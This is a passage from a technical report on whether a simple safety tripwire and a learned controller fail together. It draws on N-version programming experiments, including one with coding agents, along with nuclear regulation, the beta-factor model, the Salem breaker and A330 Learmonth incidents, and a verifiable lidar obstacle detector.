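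Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than inputs on which programs failed together, so it had not tested independence. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A group that included Kelly and was led by David Eckhardt of NASA had since collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs, developed by a process close to the one at UCLA. That group also rejected independence.

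The NASA result is the best of these answers because it provides data instead of an argument about method. But the critics were partly right about quality. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) reports that grouping the NASA programs in threes and voting on their outputs improved reliability only about fourfold on average. In a later flight-control experiment with much more thorough testing, the gain was about thirteenfold, largely because fewer programs shared the same fault.

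Bishop also suspects that the missile problem was close to a worst case. It contains many conditions of the form "A or B or C", where an error in A changes the answer only if B and C are both false. The inputs that make B and C false are the same for every program, so even unrelated errors tend to cause failures on the same inputs. The tenfold excess may therefore be high for software in general, but nobody building a new system can tell beforehand what their own excess will be.

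### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They imagine all the programmers who might have written a given program, and define θ(x) as the share of them whose programs would get input x wrong. θ is near zero for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that half the programmers would get wrong.

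Two teams that work in complete isolation are like two random draws from this population. On one particular input, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), so for that input their failures are independent. But a machine in use meets a mixture of easy and hard inputs. Averaged over that mixture, the result is:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)²

= (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term in the last line is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so it is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Since some inputs are nearly always harder than others, two such versions should on average fail together more often than the product predicts. The formula does not depend on voting, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies it to a reactor with two protection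 channels, either of which can shut the reactor down.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of tails, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected of independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, and the difference arises only because both are always tossed under the same condition.

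The foggy road from earlier is a more extreme example. There θ is 0.1 on the 1% of demands that come in fog and zero on the rest. The square of its average is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.000099, so the variance accounts for 99% of the joint failures. Once one channel has failed, we know the road is foggy, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

This makes it less likely that adding more versions will solve the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of all programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions with a majority vote would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions makes the vote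 more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they made up the distributions in these examples.

Their result is also an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair may have no failures in common or may fail on exactly the same inputs. Engineers with one tripwire and one controller need to know how much the failures of that pair overlap, and they can't learn this from the theory.

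### Making the versions different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population. A project manager can try to change that by giving the teams different programming languages, tools or methods, as Airbus did for the A320. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover such cases. If one method produces the difficulty function θA and the other produces θB, then:

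P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Different weaknesses are not enough to make the covariance negative. Suppose that one demand in 100 comes in low sun, which mainly affects cameras, and another one in 100 comes in heavy spray, which mainly affects lidars. The camera-based controller fails on 10% of demands in low sun and 1% in spray. The lidar-based tripwire fails on 1% in low sun and 10% in spray. Neither fails in good conditions. Each therefore fails on 11 demands in 10,000, and multiplying these rates predicts about 1.2 joint failures per million demands, but the actual figure is 20 per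 million even if the two fail independently within each condition.

The different sensors help, because two channels with the camera's weaknesses would have failed together about 100 times in a million. But the covariance is still positive, since both channels do worse in bad weather than in good. It would be negative only if the tripwire failed less often on the demands where the controller fails than on demands in general. Here the tripwire fails on 1% of the demands in low sun, nine times its overall rate.

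Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes two reactor programs in which a fault in one could only produce a wrong "1" and a fault in the other could only produce a wrong "0", so the two faults never caused a failure on the same demand. Littlewood and colleagues report negative covariance in one experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived, but positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data. They see no way to justify assuming a negative value for a real system. But they think real teams always differ somewhat, so joint failures should usually be rarer than Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests, if each version is equally reliable in both cases.

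They also argue that if two channels measure different physical quantities, that is a good reason to expect fewer simultaneous breakdowns, but not to expect that mistakes in the channels' software will be independent.

### Repeating the experiment with AI coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, have made it easy to produce many versions of the same program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

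| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per group of three, with voting | about 40 | 131 |

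The agents' programs failed together nearly four times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The agents' ratio is lower partly because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with its failures account for most of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, independence predicts about five joint failures, and there were 419.

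Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems. This agrees with Bishop's finding from the earlier experiments that the programming language seemed to have little to do with which faults versions shared.

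Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs checked whether the circle passing through all three points was small enough. But if the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them all. Ron and colleagues attribute the joint failures largely to parts of the specification that are difficult or ambiguous. This mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, because the condition is clear and the programs got the mathematics wrong. Some rarer failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

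Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful for coding agents, but their figures support a more cautious reading. More than half of all the failures came from the one very poor program, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times on average, and the worst failed 419 times. So voting removed the unusual errors but left the common one almost untouched. The students' programs gained far more from voting, probably because their mistakes were more varied.

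These results come from a single problem, and each model had only one attempt per language. The specification has been in print since the 1980s, so some models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training. The results also give some support to defenders of simple tripwires, because programs can't share faults they don't have. More than half of the programs, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex, had no failures in a million inputs.

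### Why testing cannot settle the question

Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot feasibly show by testing that their two channels fail independently when the reliability target is very demanding, as it is for aircraft. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, any given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Now suppose that joint failures really happen once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely produce none. The engineers would conclude that the versions are independent and would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

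A cleverer statistical method would probably not help. In the formula for the system's failure rate, the rate of joint failures is not multiplied by any small number, so engineers have to measure it as precisely as the failure rate of the whole system. That takes as much testing as they would have needed without the second version. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of the system would have to run for about 114 years before the first failure could be expected.

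Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence, but they can never confirm it at very low failure rates. At higher rates, the safeguards can be tested together, without assuming anything about independence. If the owners of a warehouse robot can accept one joint failure in 10,000 demands, about 30,000 realistic demands without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that they have met that target.

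Butler and Finelli saw one possible solution, a new formula for joint failures that contains only quantities engineers can estimate with moderate testing. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect channel comes close, but engineers have to estimate the chance that the tripwire has a fault more from proof and judgement than from tests.

### How much of this applies to a tripwire

The students and the coding agents all had to solve the same geometry problems, so they could all get them wrong in the same way. But a tripwire that compares a distance with a limit has hardly any calculations in common with a neural network that drives a car, so shared coding errors should matter much less, unless perhaps the same coding agent writes the software for both.

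Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, warn against too much confidence in systems that pair a main component with a simpler checker, such as a controller with a tripwire. They observe that software engineers argued for years about N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions of a program, but accept checkers as obviously good practice. One reason is the belief that a checker will make different errors because its task is so different from the main component's. People once had similar confidence that separately written programs would make different errors.

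Popov and Strigini find the same difficulty when they apply Eckhardt and Lee's approach to checkers. Unlike a second version of the controller, a checker also takes the controller's outputs as inputs, so its coverage can change whenever the controller does.

The example of low sun and spray shows how much shared difficulty can lower coverage. The tripwire there fails on about 1 demand in 900 overall, so an engineer who tested it separately would expect 99.9% coverage. But it is needed only when the controller fails, which happens only in bad conditions. In those conditions the tripwire fails about 1 time in 55, so its coverage is 98%. That is still well worth having, but about 16 times as many crashes get through as the engineer would expect.

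A tripwire and a controller can also share a specification. Bishop found that specifications were the main source of common faults in most of the early studies. In a German experiment with reactor software, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Tests are good at finding programmers' slips, but tests written from a faulty specification usually repeat its omissions. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the finished programs were tested against each other, every fault found came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements.

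A learned controller has no specification in the ordinary sense, but its developers still decide which situations to include in its training. They and the people who write the tripwire's rule can overlook the same hazard, such as the trailer on its side in the earlier example. Removing every programming error from the tripwire would not help in that case.

Keeping the teams even further apart can leave shared errors uncorrected. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that when one team finds an error in the specification, telling the other team removes a likely cause of failure in both channels, though it may also spread the first team's way of looking at the problem. Boeing decided against writing several versions of the 777's flight software partly because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it did not want to restrict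 the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Communication between teams is probably even more valuable for a tripwire, because a simple rule gives one team little opportunity to copy the other's programming ideas, and the tripwire may not be able to stop a hazard that only the controller's team knows about.

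## The engineering view: assume shared failure and limit it, as nuclear regulation does

Nuclear regulators have worried since the 1960s that a single cause could disable several separately built safeguards at once. They assume this can happen, look for such causes, and make the designer deal with each. The designer can prevent the cause, add a backup that it would not affect, or show that the plant would stay safe even if the safeguards failed together.

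Fog degrades both a car's camera and its lidar. The developer could keep the car off the road in fog, add a radar that fog barely affects, or cap the car's speed so low that a collision would do little harm. None of these steps depends on the camera and the lidar failing independently.

### Three design criteria for reactors

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives some of the history. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, asked manufacturers to search their designs for failures of this kind. Two years later it published the final version of its General Design Criteria, the basic design rules for US power reactors. In the introduction, the commission acknowledged that it had not yet worked out requirements for simultaneous, non-random failures of duplicated parts, but designers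 still had to consider such failures.

Three of the criteria cover situations similar to a tripwire over a learned controller. A reactor's control system adjusts the power, partly by moving control rods, much as the learned controller drives the car. The reactor's protection system shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit, much as the tripwire brakes the car.

Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits despite any single malfunction of the systems that control the chain reaction, such as rods withdrawing by accident. Engineers can list the malfunctions of a rod controller, because a rod can do little except move in, move out or stick. A learned controller can send any sequence of commands that its outputs allow, such as accelerating while swerving. To meet the same standard, a tripwire would have to cope with the worst of those sequences.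 A fixed cap on the motor's power would make this easier by limiting the harm any command could do.

Criterion 24 limits the connections between protection and control so that they do not significantly impair safety. One reason, according to NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, is that shared information can cause failures. For example, a tripwire may fail to trigger because the network wrongly reports that it is already braking.

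Criterion 22, on diversity, requires designers to use techniques such as different functions, component designs or principles of operation "to the extent practical" to prevent the loss of protection. None of the three criteria sets a failure rate or requires proof of statistical independence.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who need a number for shared failure often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that hit every channel at once. The share that hits every channel is called beta (β). If each of two channels fails on a fraction p of demands, then:

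P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%. The chance that both fail from a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The chance that both fail separately on the same demand adds only about 0.1 in 100,000. The total is about fifty times the one in a million that engineers would get by multiplying the two failure rates.

In this model, adding identical channels soon brings little benefit. A third channel would lower the joint failure rate only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000, because the shared cause would disable that channel too. Halving β instead would lower the rate to about 2.6 in 100,000. Once a plant has two channels, its engineers therefore usually gain more by looking for shared causes than by adding another channel.

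Fleming's model suits identical components, such as duplicate pumps, which have the same failure rate and often a long record of breakdowns for estimating β. It fits a controller and a tripwire poorly. Suppose the controller fails on one demand in 100 and the tripwire on one in 10,000. If 5% of the controller's failures were shared, the two would fail together on 5 demands in 10,000, which is impossible because the tripwire fails on only one. Engineers could instead apply the 5% to the tripwire's failures, which gives a shared failure rate of 5 in a million demands. But they would have no records to support that 5%, and retraining the controller could change it.

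Measuring coverage directly is better for this pair. In the example with equal failure rates, a β of 5% means assuming about 95% coverage.

Software is a problem for the model even when the channels are identical, because copies of a program share all its design faults, and β is close to 1 for those faults. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that existing analyses of common-cause failure mainly cover hardware, while most duplicated designs run similar software.

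### The Salem breakers and the rule on diverse backups

On 25 February 1983, during start-up, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down. The power that held its control rods out of the core ran through two circuit breakers. Opening either one would have let the rods drop, but both stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

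The sensors and the logic had worked, but both breakers had failed. They were of the same type, the plant had maintained both badly, and the same part had stuck in each. The manual switch worked because it also energised a second release coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to that coil as well. This added diversity inside the breaker, where the two channels had proved most alike.

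By then the NRC had spent about a decade debating what a plant should do if the rods did not go in when it needed to shut down. It ended the debate in 1984 with a regulation, 10 CFR 50.62. Every pressurized-water reactor, the type used at Salem, must have equipment, different from the normal shutdown system, that automatically starts the backup feedwater supply and stops the turbine. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for releasing the rods. Boiling-water reactors must have an alternative way to insert their rods.

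Salem's reactor came from Westinghouse, so the rule required a backup for removing heat but not a second automatic system for dropping the rods. A diverse backup can therefore do a different job from the safeguard it backs up, as long as the plant stays safe. For a car, the equivalent might be a barrier or a soft bumper instead of another set of brakes. The rule's requirement for different equipment starts at the sensor output, so a backup can comply while reading the same sensors as the system it backs up.

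### How the NRC reviews shared failures

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* applies the same thinking to digital equipment. It guides NRC staff and does not bind plant owners, but an applicant who departs from it must explain why the alternative is acceptable. The NRC published the ninth revision in May 2024. It received 35 public comments on the draft, all from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association (NRC, *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19*, 2024).

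A hidden design fault could make several "usually identical" systems fail from one cause. In the NRC's view, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but engineers can still work out its consequences. Reviewers therefore start by assuming that the failure has happened.

The review rests on a policy with four points:

1. The applicant must assess the whole plant, with the new digital system in it, and show that it has found and dealt with the ways in which shared failures could occur. More important systems need a more thorough assessment.
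2. The applicant must analyse each supposed failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk calculation, or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If it adds significant risk and no other measure is shown to be adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

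A diverse backup counts only if the applicant documents why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but "unlikely" is a much weaker standard than statistical independence. The NRC adds that when diversity is built into the digital system itself, the diverse parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could stop the plant from performing a safety function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. For a self-driving car, one such tool might be the simulator. If it represents fog badly and the developer uses it both to train the controller and to test the tripwire, both may look safer than they are.

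A reviewer may also approve a plant in which two safeguards could fail together, if a calculation shows that the consequences would be tolerable. If the shared failure coincides with a disturbance expected during the plant's life, the radiation released must stay below 10% of the guideline dose and the cooling circuit must stay intact. If it coincides with a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline dose.

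Reviewers also consider false alarms. According to the NRC, if part of the emergency cooling starts by mistake while the instruments show that all of it has started, operators may need longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

The manual controls would help less in a car. The Salem operator took about half a minute, while the simulated car described earlier left two seconds for emergency braking. A person could still stop a slow warehouse robot or a chemical process.

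A more serious limitation comes from how reviewers represent a plant. They divide it into blocks, such as a computer or a network, whose internal failures should not spread. When they suppose that one block has failed, they need not know why, so the method covers any fault in the controller, including those nobody has found. But they may then assume that the diverse blocks work as designed, which makes the method weak against a hazard that the designers of both channels overlooked, such as the trailer on its side.

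### Devices simple enough to test completely

An applicant can rule out a shared failure by testing, but only if the design is simple enough. The NRC expects the tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between modes. Testers must check all the outputs in every case, on equipment that accurately represents what the plant will install. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021), the previous revision, suggested that only a few systems with "very simple" designs could be fully tested. The current revision uses "relatively simple" instead.

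A tripwire could pass, but a small addition to its rule can make exhaustive testing impractical. Suppose the rule reads the distance to an obstacle as one of 4,096 values and the speed as one of 1,024, and also checks whether the car is already braking. A computer running a million tests a second could test all 8.4 million or so combinations in about eight seconds. Now suppose an engineer makes the rule wait for three dangerous readings in a row, so that the car doesn't brake for a stray reflection. Testing every sequence of three readings would take about 19 million years. A tester who could set the rule's internal counter directly would need only about 25 million tests, but would have to know that the rule stores nothing else between readings.

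No one could test a network that drives from camera images in this way, so a reviewer following the NRC's guide would have to assume that it fails. The reviewer might not have to assume this of the tripwire. This gives the case for simplicity some official support, although complete testing, like a proof, cannot show that the tripwire's limit is right.

The NRC also lets applicants propose methods other than diversity and testing. Its example is a watchdog timer, a small device that receives a regular signal from a computer and puts the equipment into its safe state if the signal stops. The timer must not depend on the software it monitors. NEI had asked for this example, citing a 2014 letter from the NRC's independent advisers.

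A watchdog is about the simplest tripwire there is, and it shows how narrow the benefit of simplicity can be. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), in *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"*, lists new kinds of shared failure that software introduces. A watchdog can catch a processor that silently locks up, or a program that runs out of time before completing its safety checks. It would usually miss a program that carries out an unintended function on schedule. A neural network that fails to recognise a pedestrian also runs on schedule, so a watchdog protects far better against computer crashes than against bad decisions.

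### Allowing plants to do without a diverse backup

The NRC's 1993 policy left designers less choice. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a suitable substitute. In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk analysis instead, even if this meant having no automatic diverse backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners agreed, with edits, in May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gave the staff the new text.

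In the basic risk analysis, the analyst deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that the shared failure has a probability of 1, then calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The failure counts as insignificant if this increase is below one in a million per year and the increase in large early releases of radioactivity is below one in ten million per year. If the application also satisfies the NRC's wider principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins, normal design and checking practices are enough.

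The risk added by losing the safety function depends heavily on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the other systems would prevent core damage in all but one case in 1,000. If the plant needs the function once in 10,000 years, losing it adds an average of one core-damage event per 10 million years, which is within the limit. If the plant needs it every year, losing it adds one per 1,000 years, which is 1,000 times the limit.

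The equivalent for a learned controller is to assume the tripwire has zero coverage and estimate how many accidents would follow. If that number is tolerable, as it may be for a slow robot in an empty warehouse, the tripwire's independence hardly matters. Otherwise, the developer needs good evidence of coverage or a further safeguard.

Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, made the industry's case for the change on behalf of NEI. The NRC adopted the 1993 policy when nuclear plants had little experience with digital equipment and few standards for it. Aviation, chemical plants and other industries have since provided that experience and those standards. Diverse backups also cost money and add complexity, which discourages owners from upgrading obsolete equipment. One utility reported that digital upgrades to its feedwater and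 turbine controls had cut the associated reactor shutdowns by 74% to 95%.

Campbell's best argument is that diversity does little about wrong requirements, which were also a main source of shared faults in the early software experiments. He cites research that found requirements errors were the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events it examined. He also describes trials in which engineers received designs with known defects but were not told about them. The engineers found the defects using modern hazard analysis, which works through how a system's control actions could become unsafe. These included some defects that traditional diversity had not dealt with effectively.

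He also argued that the NRC had misread its own Criterion 22. The criterion requires design techniques "such as" diversity, so in his view it permits others.

These arguments support adding hazard analysis more than they support removing backups, and Campbell himself calls the two complementary. The utility's figures count shutdowns caused by ordinary control systems. They are good evidence that digital controls cause fewer shutdowns, but they do not measure how often duplicate protection systems would both fail to act. The trials show that hazard analysis can find hidden defects, but not how many it misses.

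The case against relaxing the policy rests largely on a lack of data, and the NRC's own staff made much of that case. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of shared digital failures reliably. The staff would therefore not approve a calculation that treated such a failure as improbable in a highly important system because of good design. NEI later objected to assigning these failures a probability of 1, because combining it with other cautious assumptions, such as those in fire analysis, could distort the result. It wanted to use best estimates where justified. The NRC replied that the data did not support any best estimates, but that reviewers could accept a cautious value below 1 if there were good technical reasons for it.

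A risk model can still be flawed even when the analyst assumes the worst about probability. Dorman acknowledged that current models leave out details of digital hardware and software, and NEI pointed out that most do not represent failures that spread across systems. If a model omits the fact that two systems run the same program, the analyst can assume that one will certainly fail and still count on the other to work. The NRC tells reviewers to check for such links, but they can check only for those that someone has identified.

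The NRC's independent advisers judged the new approach reasonable and stressed the value of manual backups that do not depend on software. NEI had wanted plants to be allowed to use risk analysis for the manual controls too, but the staff had considered that impractical. The commissioners went further than their staff and allowed applicants to propose an alternative.

The change is easier to defend for a reactor than for a driverless car. A reactor without one diverse backup still has other safety systems, a containment building and trained operators. If a car has one learned controller and one tripwire and both fail, it may have little protection left except its seat belts and airbags.

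### Changes in 2026 and regulators' views on AI

The NRC is still making digital upgrades easier. US plant owners may make some changes without its prior approval, but they have read its older guidance as requiring approval for changes to reactor protection systems. In November 2026 the NRC proposed removing the wording that led to this reading, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until later in December.

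The same draft makes clear that the guidance's "qualitative assessment" is meant to address shared software failures. The assessment is a judgement based on the design's features, the quality of its development and its operating record. The NRC's reviewers accept it as sufficient only for systems of lower importance. If owners relied on it for reactor protection, they would be approving their own changes by a less rigorous method than the reviewers would use.

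The reactor rules are also being rewritten more broadly. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported on a 553-page proposal in July. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists changes from a September announcement. They concern matters such as earthquakes, control-room staffing and reporting, but not diverse backups.

In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles, not binding requirements. Under these principles, developers should consider how an AI system could fail, how serious the consequences would be and how much the system does without human involvement. They should also keep applying established safety engineering.

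That advice fits the NRC's practice of assuming that a complex digital system has failed and asking what still protects the plant. A reviewer can ask this about a neural network without understanding how it works. The developer has the harder task of documenting why whatever misleads the network is unlikely to defeat the tripwire too, when nobody can predict what will mislead the network.

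## Do the controller and the tripwire share sensors, computers or actuators?

A flawless rule still fails if its data are wrong. A tripwire that brakes for anything closer than 20 metres does nothing while its lidar shows an empty road, and if the network uses the same lidar, the car drives on. Littlewood and Rushby gave such shared mechanisms a separate term, M1, which no improvement to the rule can reduce. People disagree about how much engineers can do about them. Those who trust tripwires think that giving the tripwire its own sensor and computer leaves it little in common with the controller. Sceptics answer that the two must still share something, because they observe the same road and stop the same car.

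### From the sensor to the brakes

The most obvious link is a shared sensor, but a tripwire with its own lidar can still fail along with the network. The two lidars may be the same model with the same firmware fault, or the same film of mud may cover both. Both channels also need the car's speed, and would probably get it from the same wheel sensors. If those sensors read low, the network drives toward an obstacle too fast and the tripwire calculates too short a stopping distance.

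A tripwire that compares a distance with a limit needs software to turn laser echoes into distances and separate obstacles from the road surface. If the controller and the tripwire both use the output of one such program, its faults affect both, even if the two run on different computers. If they share a computer, a heavy load from the controller's neural network can also delay the tripwire's response until braking no longer helps.

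Finally, both channels usually command the same brakes, which can fail for both, as the circuit breakers did at Salem. Even working brakes may be too weak. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) requires the fallback to have more authority over the actuators than the learned controller, because otherwise it cannot undo what the controller did. A car normally meets this requirement when it is speeding up towards an obstacle, since its brakes are stronger than its motor. A drone might not meet it if its learned controller can already use full thrust.

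### The A330 upset near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down off Western Australia without any command from the pilots. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling.

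A protective function caused both dives. The flight computers monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when it exceeds a limit. This function is a tripwire as this report uses the term, although neither it nor the aircraft's normal flight control was learned.

Three separate units supplied the angle of attack, and one had started sending short, false spikes. Taking the middle of the three readings would have ignored the spikes, but the designers chose not to do that because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong at once and outvote the correct one on the left. An earlier version of the algorithm had rejected a correct sensor on a test flight in 1991, when the two on the other side were temporarily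 wrong.

The version that went into service averaged the left reading and one of the right ones, and used all three only to spot outliers. If either of the two differed too much from the middle reading, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Then they accepted the next pair of readings without the usual checks, even if it contained a second spike.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulation with a spike of 50.6 degrees and a true angle of 2.3 degrees. The two averaged about 26 degrees, which looked like a severe stall. The stall protection and a related mechanism moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain's stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

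Each of the aircraft's three primary flight computers had a command channel and a monitoring channel, with separate processors, power supplies and memories, and with software written by different teams from one specification. But the monitoring channel did the same calculation on readings from the same units, so it also produced a dive command. Because it sampled the readings at slightly different moments, it did report a fault, but only after the dive had begun. Other primary computers then took over, using the same algorithm, and the aircraft dived again less than three minutes later.

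In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a dive that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one way false readings could cause such a dive, with two of the three units wrong at the same time, and estimated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The design was still good by ordinary standards. The algorithm had filtered out nearly all the spikes that day, and this was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for an event of this severity. But the accident is evidence against the belief that engineers can list in advance the ways a sensor will go wrong. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau drew the same lesson and told designers to expect patterns of false data that nobody has seen before.

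The faulty unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so airspeed, altitude and angle of attack all went wrong together. A tripwire that checks both distance and speed similarly gains little from the second measurement if a single processor handles both.

### A detector with known limits

One remedy is to give the tripwire its own path from sensor to decision, built from parts whose limits engineers can calculate. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for obstacle detection. The researchers chose obstacles because the automated system had missed or ignored something in its path in all four fatal crashes for which they had public investigation reports.

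Their tripwire uses Depth Clustering, a classical lidar program that contains no neural network. The program does not classify obstacles, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross.

A lidar of this type has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. The program calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a truck. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

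The beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle far away can fit between two of them. The same group had worked out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) how tall an obstacle must be for the program to be certain of finding it. The exact answer rises in steps, because there are only so many beams, but a straight line drawn above the steps gives a simpler and more cautious rule. The program always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

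y ≥ kx + b

Here k and b are constants that depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.03 and b is 0.12 metres. An obstacle 0.75 metres tall, about as tall as the back of a saloon car, is then certain to show up at any distance up to 21 metres, because 0.03 × 21 + 0.12 = 0.75.

This distance sets a speed limit, since the car has to be able to stop within it. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after a delay L and then brakes with deceleration a, it needs a stopping distance D of:

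D = v × L + v² / (2a)

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. Its highest safe speed for a 0.75-metre obstacle was 17.71 metres per second (about 64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. At 108 km/h the car would need about 60 metres to stop, and with the constants above the guarantee would cover only obstacles at least 1.9 metres tall.

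A better lidar allows a much higher speed. The 64-beam lidar on Waymo's research cars can detect anything half a metre tall across its whole 75-metre range, which would allow about 120 km/h with the same brakes and delay. The assumed delay is too short, because the program takes 40 milliseconds on a small embedded computer, but correcting for this lowers the 64 km/h limit by less than 1 km/h.

The group tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 sightings of obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic check flagged 163 as possible misses, but the researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was real. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was too large or misplaced, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle in two. Zero misses in 7,565 independent sightings would suggest a true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500,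 but many of these sightings came from successive frames of the same vehicle, so the evidence is weaker.

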